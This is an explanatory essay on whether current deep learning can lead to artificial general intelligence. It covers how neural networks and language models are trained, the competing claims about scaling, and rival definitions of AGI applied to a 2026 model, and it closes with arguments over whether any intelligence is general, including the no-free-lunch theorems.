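# Can current deep learning lead to artificial general intelligence?

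## What does it mean to ask whether deep learning leads to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, though definitions vary widely. Deep learning is the method behind almost every leading AI system of 2026. Developers take a neural network, a large mathematical function with many layers and adjustable numbers, and change those numbers until the network makes fewer errors on data or earns more reward. Researchers disagree about whether this method can lead to AGI, partly because they interpret the question differently.

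Deep learning's first famous successes were narrow systems, which developers built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought play at that level was at least ten years away. But AlphaGo could only play Go. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, a network trained only to continue text, did respectably on many language tasks without retraining when a user typed a few examples into its input. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) attributes that breadth to scaling alone, meaning more computing power, data and parameters with much the same method. If scaling had made a text predictor that broad, it was natural to ask how much broader further scaling could make it.

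### How a neural network learns

Suppose someone wants to predict what flats in one city sell for. The simplest model has one adjustable number, the weight *w*, and predicts that price = *w* × floor area, with price in thousands of euros and area in square metres. The first flat in the data has 50 square metres and sold for 200,000 euros. If *w* starts at 3, the model predicts 150,000 euros, so its error is 50 in units of a thousand euros. Squaring the error gives a loss of 2,500, and training adjusts *w* to make this loss smaller.

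Calculus gives the slope of the loss, which is how fast it changes as *w* changes. Here the slope is −5,000, so raising *w* lowers the loss. The training program then moves *w* a small step in the helpful direction:

new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.0001, *w* rises to 3.5 and the prediction to 175,000. Another round brings the prediction to 187,500. The error halves each time. This procedure is called gradient descent, and it also trains the largest networks.

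A real network has more weights, arranged in layers. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of these weights, or parameters. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear rule (for instance, turning negative totals into zero) and passes the result to the next layer. Without the non-linear rule, a hundred layers could compute no more than one layer could. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find the slope for every weight at once. If a regularity such as "top floors cost more" helps to predict prices, training tends to build it into the weights without anyone writing it in.

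Suppose the flats in the data are all in one city and measure between 30 and 120 square metres. The training distribution is the pattern of cases that the data come from, including how often each kind occurs. A 70-square-metre flat around the corner may be absent from the data and still fit the pattern, and a model that prices it well is generalising. A 400-square-metre barn in the countryside is out-of-distribution. With *w* = 4, the model prices the barn at 1.6 million euros, and its output doesn't show that the barn is unlike the flats in the data. A 70-square-metre flat in another country is also out-of-distribution, even though its floor area is within the range in the data. It can be hard to tell what is out-of-distribution for a network trained on much of the internet.

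### From predicting text to taking actions

A large language model is a neural network that does the same kind of thing with text. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If a text reads "The capital of Norway is Oslo" and the model gave "Oslo" a probability of 0.25, the loss for that token is about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.69. During a stage called pretraining, gradient descent reduces this loss over an enormous amount of text. To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

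The training objective alone does not determine what a model can do. Sceptics often say that language models are "just predicting the next token". *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, accepts this as a description of the mechanism, but adds that the models had to form complex representations of language to predict as well as they now do.

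Pretraining produces a model that continues text but doesn't necessarily help users. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples and ratings of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model produces complete attempts at a task and a procedure scores them, for example by running a program the model wrote against a set of tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring sequences of tokens more probable. Unlike pretraining, which rewards a model for matching what people wrote, reinforcement learning rewards it for results, so it can reinforce a solution that no person ever wrote.

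After that the developers usually freeze the weights. A model in use can still adapt, but only to material in its context window, the limited stretch of tokens it can take in at one time. The window holds the user's request, any documents and the model's own output so far. Adapting in this way is called in-context learning, and GPT-3's use of typed examples was one case. The examples have no effect once they leave the window, because the weights never changed. Continual learning would mean retaining what is learned from new experience without losing earlier skills, and its absence comes up often in arguments about AGI.

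An agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Since a language model can only output tokens, it needs software around it, called the harness, to turn some of those tokens into actions. For example, an agent might be asked to find out why a program crashes. The harness puts the request and a list of available tools into the model's context window. The model writes a command to open a file, the harness runs it and adds the file's contents to the window, and the model writes its next command. This loop may run hundreds of times. When the window fills up, the harness can store a summary in a file for the model to reopen later. Whether that file counts as memory or as a workaround for not having any is a matter of taste. An agent's success or failure therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

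### Three claims about the path

People who say that deep learning is, or is not, the path to AGI may be making any of three claims.

The scaling claim is that developers can reach AGI by adding computing power, data and parameters while doing pretraining and reinforcement learning much as they do now. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, comes close to this view. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as "70 to 80% there" and expecting AGI within a couple of years, with better pretraining making every later step easier. But he also described OpenAI's next model as the result of about two years of research, which is more than just increasing scale. It is hard to find a prominent person who argues that scaling would be enough without any new ideas.

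The additions claim is that the recipe will be enough once some missing components are added. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be needed. The gaps he named were learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

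People who hold the replacement claim agree that some part of the current approach must be replaced, but they disagree about which part. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, told the same Davos gathering that training language models, or training on text alone, will never produce human-level intelligence. His proposed alternative is still a neural network trained by gradient descent, but it learns to predict what happens in the world at a more abstract level than words or pixels. He therefore supports deep learning while rejecting language models as the path to AGI.

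Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to something more basic, the training of large feedforward circuits, in which numbers pass through a fixed series of layers from input to output. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, he argues that such a circuit must be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, so it needs vast amounts of data and ends up with gaps. His example is that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. This is decent evidence of gaps in Go networks, but extending it to language models takes a further argument, because they feed their output back in as input and so are not limited to one pass through the layers. If Russell is right, though, his objection may also apply to LeCun's alternative.

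The line between adding to current architectures and replacing them is blurry, and reporters have put Hassabis on both sides of it. In 2025 The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030* grouped him with LeCun as holding that AGI needs entirely new architectures. A "breakthrough" in memory could be a module that engineers attach to a transformer or a new design that makes the transformer obsolete. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has bet that researchers will find another architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that scaling will not reach AGI. Altman's quoted words are weaker than that headline, because he predicts that a better architecture exists without saying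 that AGI depends on finding it. The transformer's successor could also be another deep network.

The "present recipe" also changes over time. In 2020 it meant next-token prediction on more text. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has since come into heavy use, and people now propose to scale that too. Someone who said in 2020 that scaling GPT-3 would never be enough may have been right about that year's recipe, but that would not automatically make them right about the recipe of 2026.

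By late 2026, experts had not settled whether current architectures need additions or replacement. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, November 2026) treats scaling and paradigm shifts as separate routes, although it concerns the step from AGI to superintelligence. A Russian news summary of the essay, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), says current models are weak at continual learning, modelling the world, decision-making and forming new concepts. It reports that scientists do not agree on whether developing existing architectures can remove these weaknesses.

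None of the three claims implies a date for AGI. Hassabis expects AGI to require breakthroughs, yet he put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50%. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that extrapolating from the scaling of language models may forecast progress well even if they never reach AGI, because laboratories already have candidate paradigms, would try them within months of progress stalling, and would then resume scaling from where they left off. That is a guess about how quickly researchers would replace their methods, and a sceptic can reject it. But it does show that even if language models are not enough, it doesn't follow that AGI is far away.

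### What the AAAI survey asked

The figure that sceptics cite most often is that 76% of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (wording as quoted in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). A panel of 24 experienced researchers surveyed the AAAI community while working on a report about the future of the field from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research (AAAI, 2025).

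This question concerns only the scaling claim. A respondent who agreed with Hassabis about needing one or two breakthroughs could tick "unlikely", and so could one who thought neural networks were a mistake from the start. The press narrowed the question further to language models, although AAAI's phrase covers every current approach to AI. Live Science reported it as being about scaling large language models, and The Decoder ran a similar headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

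In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning estimated that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Such a system would be much more than a language model with better memory, so many of these researchers probably stood closer to replacement than Hassabis does. However, the figure concerns only reasoning, not AGI as a whole.

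There are other reasons to be cautious about the 76% figure. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body. The 76% may therefore come from fewer than 475 people, and from those most interested in the subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also points out that experts have no track record in predicting AGI and that their answers shift substantially with the framing of the question. Their answers also shift over time. In a 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, a concept close to AGI, by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, that date was 2047.

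The date of the AAAI survey therefore matters a lot, because it records what a group of mostly academic researchers thought by March 2025, before any of the systems of 2026 existed. According to Live Science, some of them thought progress had stalled because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, which came out that August. Not all researchers were pessimistic at the time. In April 2025 The Decoder reported that DeepMind's researchers saw no fundamental blockers to going beyond human-level capabilities under the current paradigm, "broadly interpreted", a qualifier that leaves plenty of room for additions to the paradigm.

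Respondents may have had different ideas of AGI in mind, since the field has no agreed formal definition. Brockman describes AGI as a system with uneven abilities that can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Hassabis requires every cognitive capability that humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. The two could agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

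## What do people mean by general intelligence?

In 1997, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" for systems that rival the human brain and can do any job that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in 2001, and it became the title of a book. The book put more weight on learning, saying that an AGI should also learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was built. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes this history. Later definitions differ on whether an AGI has to learn new things or only do what people can do, and on how many tasks it must be able to do.

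### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence for any machine at all. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and reduced them to one idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned the idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

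Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. The agent, π, is any rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess is an environment, and so is guessing how many of two coins will land heads. The rewards stand in for goals, so an agent rewarded for winning at chess has the goal of winning. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. E is the infinite set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

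K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simpler environments count for more. The weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence.

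Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game with K = 3 and chess with K = 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. (Realistic values of K would be much larger.) A program that plays perfect chess but earns nothing in the guessing game scores about 0.001. A crude learner that earns half the reward in the guessing game and nothing at chess scores 0.0625, 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple but more general learner. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

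Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they wanted a definition and not a test. The formula also doesn't set a score above which a system counts as generally intelligent. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. A measure this broad may therefore have little to do with the breadth of human abilities, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about AGI.

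### Learning as the measure

Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a program with built-in perfect strategies scores at least as well as one that has to work them out. François Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence should not give credit for built-in strategies in this way. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he contrasts intelligence as a collection of skills with intelligence as a general ability to learn, and defines it as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how little experience and prior knowledge a system needs to master new tasks. The measure takes into account the scope of tasks, how much they differ from what the system has met before, the knowledge it started with, and the practice it gets. If two people start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, one after fifty games and the other after fifty thousand, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

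*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, quotes him calling intelligence a process and skill its output. One speaker likes the definition but doubts that it covers everything people mean by intelligence. That doubt seems fair, since most people would call a doctor who learned slowly but now diagnoses brilliantly intelligent.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments that applies Chollet's idea. It measures efficiency by the number of actions a system needs to solve an environment on first contact. A system beats the benchmark if, averaged over the private environments, it is at least as efficient as people. This makes people and machines easy to compare. But this measure leaves out the enormous amount of text a language model was trained on, which Chollet's 2019 definition would count against the model.

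### People as the yardstick

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI, a grid that rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. Level 1 is "Emerging". Above it, a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as general, a system must reach its level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, which only plays Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. The leading systems of about 2024 were general but only Emerging, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

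The grid has only two columns for generality, narrow and general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between them, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five degrees of generality. Morris and colleagues also judge a system only by how well it performs, not by the process it uses. Much of the argument about whether AGI has arrived is over whether performance alone is the right test.

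*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics.

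| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tests of long-term storage include remembering yesterday's conversation and applying a rule the user gave earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on these tests. In August 2026, the project's website still listed the totals of 27% and 57% and had no score for a newer model.

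Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that averaging hides weak abilities. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the definition because the equal weights and the way of adapting human tests to machines are also choices, and because it doesn't say whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

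Google DeepMind's 2026 framework also has ten faculties, but they include attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and reporting a separate percentile for each faculty, with no total score. But they say that tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition have large gaps, so the framework cannot yet show whether any system is AGI.

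Legg, one of its authors, also uses a looser scale. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories and compose symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Two people who expect the same progress could therefore disagree by several years about when AGI will arrive, because they define it differently.

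### Economic value and the 1911 test

OpenAI's Charter, its mission statement, defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this definition involves a value judgement, because wages, regulation and institutions determine what counts as valuable. The definition also doesn't exclude physical work, so an AI that could not build a house or nurse a patient might not qualify as AGI, however intelligent it was.

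OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also had a cruder test, which was whether an AI could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone generates billions without being generally intelligent. Less money now depends on the definition. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contract now has a fixed term instead of a clause triggered by AGI.

Demis Hassabis wants a much higher bar for AGI. In February 2026 he proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then seeing whether it could derive general relativity independently, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that if it could, "that would be AGI".

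A system could not pass the 1911 test by recall, provided that no later text leaks into its training data. But almost every human would fail the test, so failure would not show that a system lacks human-level intelligence. It might fail only because there isn't enough text from before 1911 to train on. Passing would be astonishing, but it would not show that the system could follow a film or learn an office job. Hassabis's idea of AGI is broader than this test. He told CMSWire that "general" means general learning, the ability to acquire new knowledge in any domain.

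### Doing or learning, and how widely

The definitions vary along two axes. One runs from doing tasks to learning them, and the other is the range of tasks.

| Definition | Doing or learning | Range of tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Both: reward counts, including reward earned while learning | Every environment in E | No pass mark |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Learning | A chosen scope, such as unfamiliar games | Human efficiency, in ARC-AGI-3 |
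| Levels of AGI | Mostly doing | Most non-physical tasks | A percentile of skilled adults |
| OpenAI Charter | Doing | Most economically valuable work | Outperforming humans |
| Ten-ability profile | Mostly doing, with tests of memory and adaptation | Ten cognitive abilities | 100% |
| Minimal AGI | Doing | Typical human cognitive tasks | Handling what most people can |
| 1911 test | Discovering something new | One problem in physics | General relativity |

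Two hypothetical pharmacists illustrate why the first axis matters. One knows every drug on the market but can never learn about a new one, while the other knows none but could master the job in a month. Only the first is useful today, but in ten years the second will be far better. Large language models have so far been more like the first, although in-context learning lets them use new information while it remains in the context window. People who define AGI by what a system can do tend to be more impressed by these models than people who define it by what a system can learn.

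### One model under seven definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and people disagreed about whether it was AGI. Greg Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that Astra fails at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

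Under the Charter's definition, Astra probably isn't AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows that involve several steps and applications. Reliability is also a problem. Few employers would be happy with a 50% success rate, and Huxiu reports that the length of work Astra can do alone falls from 12 hours at that rate to 70 minutes at 80%.

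How well a system does by Chollet's measure depends on the harness. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one. The foundation that runs the benchmark says that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Nobody has published a ten-ability score for Astra, but part of it can be worked out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics test. That result would add nothing to the total, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics. If Astra still scores zero for long-term storage, its total cannot exceed 90%. Huxiu reports that Astra invents its own notation in unfamiliar environments, more efficiently than the median person, but discards it afterwards and cannot build on it in later tasks.

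A harness could save that notation in a file. Researchers disagree about whether this would count as memory, so the same product could pass under one approach and fail under another. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and search tools as "contortions" that hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they admit this is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

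Of these definitions, Astra comes closest to meeting Minimal AGI. It can do many of the cognitive tasks that people typically do, but Walsh's example of the eight-year-old counts against it if "can handle" means doing nearly all of them. On the Levels of AGI scale, Astra is surely above Competent in mathematics. Its general level is harder to determine because that would require comparing it with skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

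We can't use the other two definitions to decide whether Astra has general intelligence. Astra would almost certainly have a higher universal intelligence than Deep Blue, but nobody can compute the number, and there is no threshold to compare it with. Astra can't take the 1911 test because its training data includes general relativity. Someone would have to train a new model from scratch, so the test measures a training method more than any existing system.

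Sam Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while also suggesting that it is "sort of" here. Walsh agreed that AGI is a marketing term but told Information Age that it matters to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

### The argument that AGI has already arrived

Brockman was not the first to say that AGI had arrived. In 2023, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared that year's language models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was cruder than its successors but already general-purpose. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* notes that Gubrud has also said AGI is here.

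In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) propose judging machines as we judge people, by accumulating evidence rather than relying on a single decisive test. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues conclude that leading language models meet the first two tiers, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third because few humans reach it.

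Much of their evidence was about a year old or less when they published. In March 2025, people in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes other evidence from the article: gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems proved together with mathematicians, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. The evidence has since become stronger. Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which at least approaches the third tier.

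Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues in Nature that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. Chen and colleagues can dismiss this objection because it is about how models work, and they judge models by what they do. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. This objection is much stronger because it is also about what models do.

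Chen and colleagues complain about sceptics who retreat to a new demand after each success, but Marcus has demanded reliability since at least 2022. His definition from that year, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), required "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Astra's drop from 12 hours to 70 minutes is evidence that models still fall short of that standard.

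*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Nature article, objects that the article moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they meant the same thing. General intelligence comes in degrees, while many people use "AGI" as the name of a milestone. One can therefore accept that language models have some general intelligence, as the first two tiers suggest, and still deny that they have the breadth of human ability. Chen and colleagues also assume that humans have general intelligence. They mention the view that nobody does, which would mean dropping the word "general", but set it aside as too far removed from most debate about AI.

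## Is any intelligence general, or are humans specialists too?

Yann LeCun argues that nobody has general intelligence, a view that Chen and colleagues set aside. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that the concept "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. If LeCun is right, the question of whether deep learning can lead to general intelligence is badly posed, because no such thing exists.

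Legg and Hutter's formula measures universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every environment a computer could simulate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum, with human-level AGI somewhere below it. Hassabis drew much the same distinction when he called brains "extremely general" but conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from.

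The two men weren't arguing about how close AGI is. Even Hassabis said at Davos a month later that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

### The case that humans are specialists

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors developed his remarks into a full argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that people call human intelligence general for two reasons: an average educated adult can do many kinds of thing, such as planning, moving around, recognising objects and thinking abstractly, and people can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to medicine. They think both reasons are circular, because anyone who gives them defines generality by what humans do and then holds up humans as the model of it.

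They argue that evolution specialised humans for survival in the physical world. Walking feels simple to us and chess feels difficult, but walking is difficult for computers and chess turned out to be much easier. People overlook their own specialisation because they can't see their blind spots. LeCun, quoted in Fast Company (2025), similarly says that we are general across the problems we can imagine, but that there are many we can't imagine.

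Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Carlsen, their main example, shows how far a human can adapt to chess, yet he would lose to a modern program, and such programs are no longer particularly hard to write. LeCun attributes this to the brain's lack of the speed and memory needed to explore the tree of possible moves.

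Hassabis answered that it was amazing humans had invented chess at all, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. That isn't quite decisive, because people designing a game for other people would naturally make one that suits human minds. His other example, the Boeing 747, is better because the laws of aerodynamics don't depend on what suits human minds. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". But none of our ancestors had to design an aircraft wing, so people must be able to learn a much wider range of things than evolution selected for.

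The chess example is also about how well people do one task, whereas generality is about how many tasks they can do. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but nobody would call it more general than a person. In Johnson's summary, Chen and colleagues similarly hold that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no individual can do every cognitive task. Chess is also an odd example of a blind spot, because people know that computers beat them at it.

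### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills rather than by a checklist of skills, which would never be complete. They think a good definition must be consistent and describe something possible and measurable, so they reject three definitions of AGI. They reject Legg and Hutter's because no finite system could satisfy it, and the ten-ability definition because it inconsistently treats human breadth as general. They reject the OpenAI Charter's because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

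They expect specialised systems to do best, and say that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. But SAI is a very demanding kind of generality, because a system that could learn to outdo people at every human task would count as AGI under almost any definition in use. One learner could produce many specialists, including one for proteins and one for laundry, and still be general in roughly the sense Hassabis has in mind.

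Speed is also hard to measure. Suppose a program masters a board game in an hour by playing a million games against itself, and a person reaches the same level in a month after two hundred games. The program took less time, but the person needed far less experience, so Chollet's measure could favour the person. Goldfeder and colleagues mention both speed and efficiency but don't choose a unit. They also leave "utility" undefined, even though it determines which non-human tasks an SAI must be able to learn.

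### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s mostly associated with the computer scientist David Wolpert. According to one of them, if we average over all possible problems, weighted equally, every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen.

Suppose a forager finds red, blue and black berries, and each colour is either safe or poisonous. In machine-learning terms, the colours are three inputs with binary labels, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions from colours to labels. The forager knows whether red and blue are safe and has to guess about black. A "copier" guesses that black has the same label as blue, while a "contrarian" guesses that it has the other label.

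| Red | Blue | Black (unseen) | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Safe | Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |

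Both are right in four cases out of eight, and a cleverer rule would do no better. Whatever the forager learned about red and blue berries, black ones could still be safe or poisonous, so any guess is right in one of the two remaining cases and wrong in the other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a larger example with eight kinds of oatmeal, six of which the learner has tasted. Every learner still averages 50% accuracy on the other two.

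Goldfeder and colleagues infer that no general-purpose algorithm can be best at everything, and that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting the problems it targets. They add that a finite amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost none for each. But the energy argument treats the tasks as separate, whereas a child who learns to add doesn't learn the infinitely many possible sums one at a time.

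The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. If all eight possibilities are equally likely, a berry expert is also right only half the time. Specialists can outperform general learners only if real problems contain patterns that specialists can exploit. If many different problems share some of those patterns, a general learner can exploit them too.

### Why learning works anyway

Giving the eight possibilities equal weight assumes that knowing about the red and blue berries doesn't help us predict the black ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore regard the equal weighting as an assumption that learning is impossible, and they see no reason to accept it. Simple patterns might instead be more common. If "all safe" and "all poisonous" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six possibilities have 1/12 each, the copier is right two-thirds of the time and the contrarian one-third.

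Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real-world data tends to be simple. Like Legg and Hutter, they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data almost never has a short description. The chance that a random string of bits can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string is at most about one in 500,000. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in tables and image collections, storing each network together with the information needed to correct its predictions. In most cases this took far less space than storing the labels directly, so the labels could not have been random.

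They also found that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advert clicks and flight delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained image-recognition networks on the pictures. Such networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, and in these pictures they were not. The networks still predicted well, and a preference for simple solutions accounted for almost all of their success at generalising. This is good evidence that the same inductive bias can help in very different domains.

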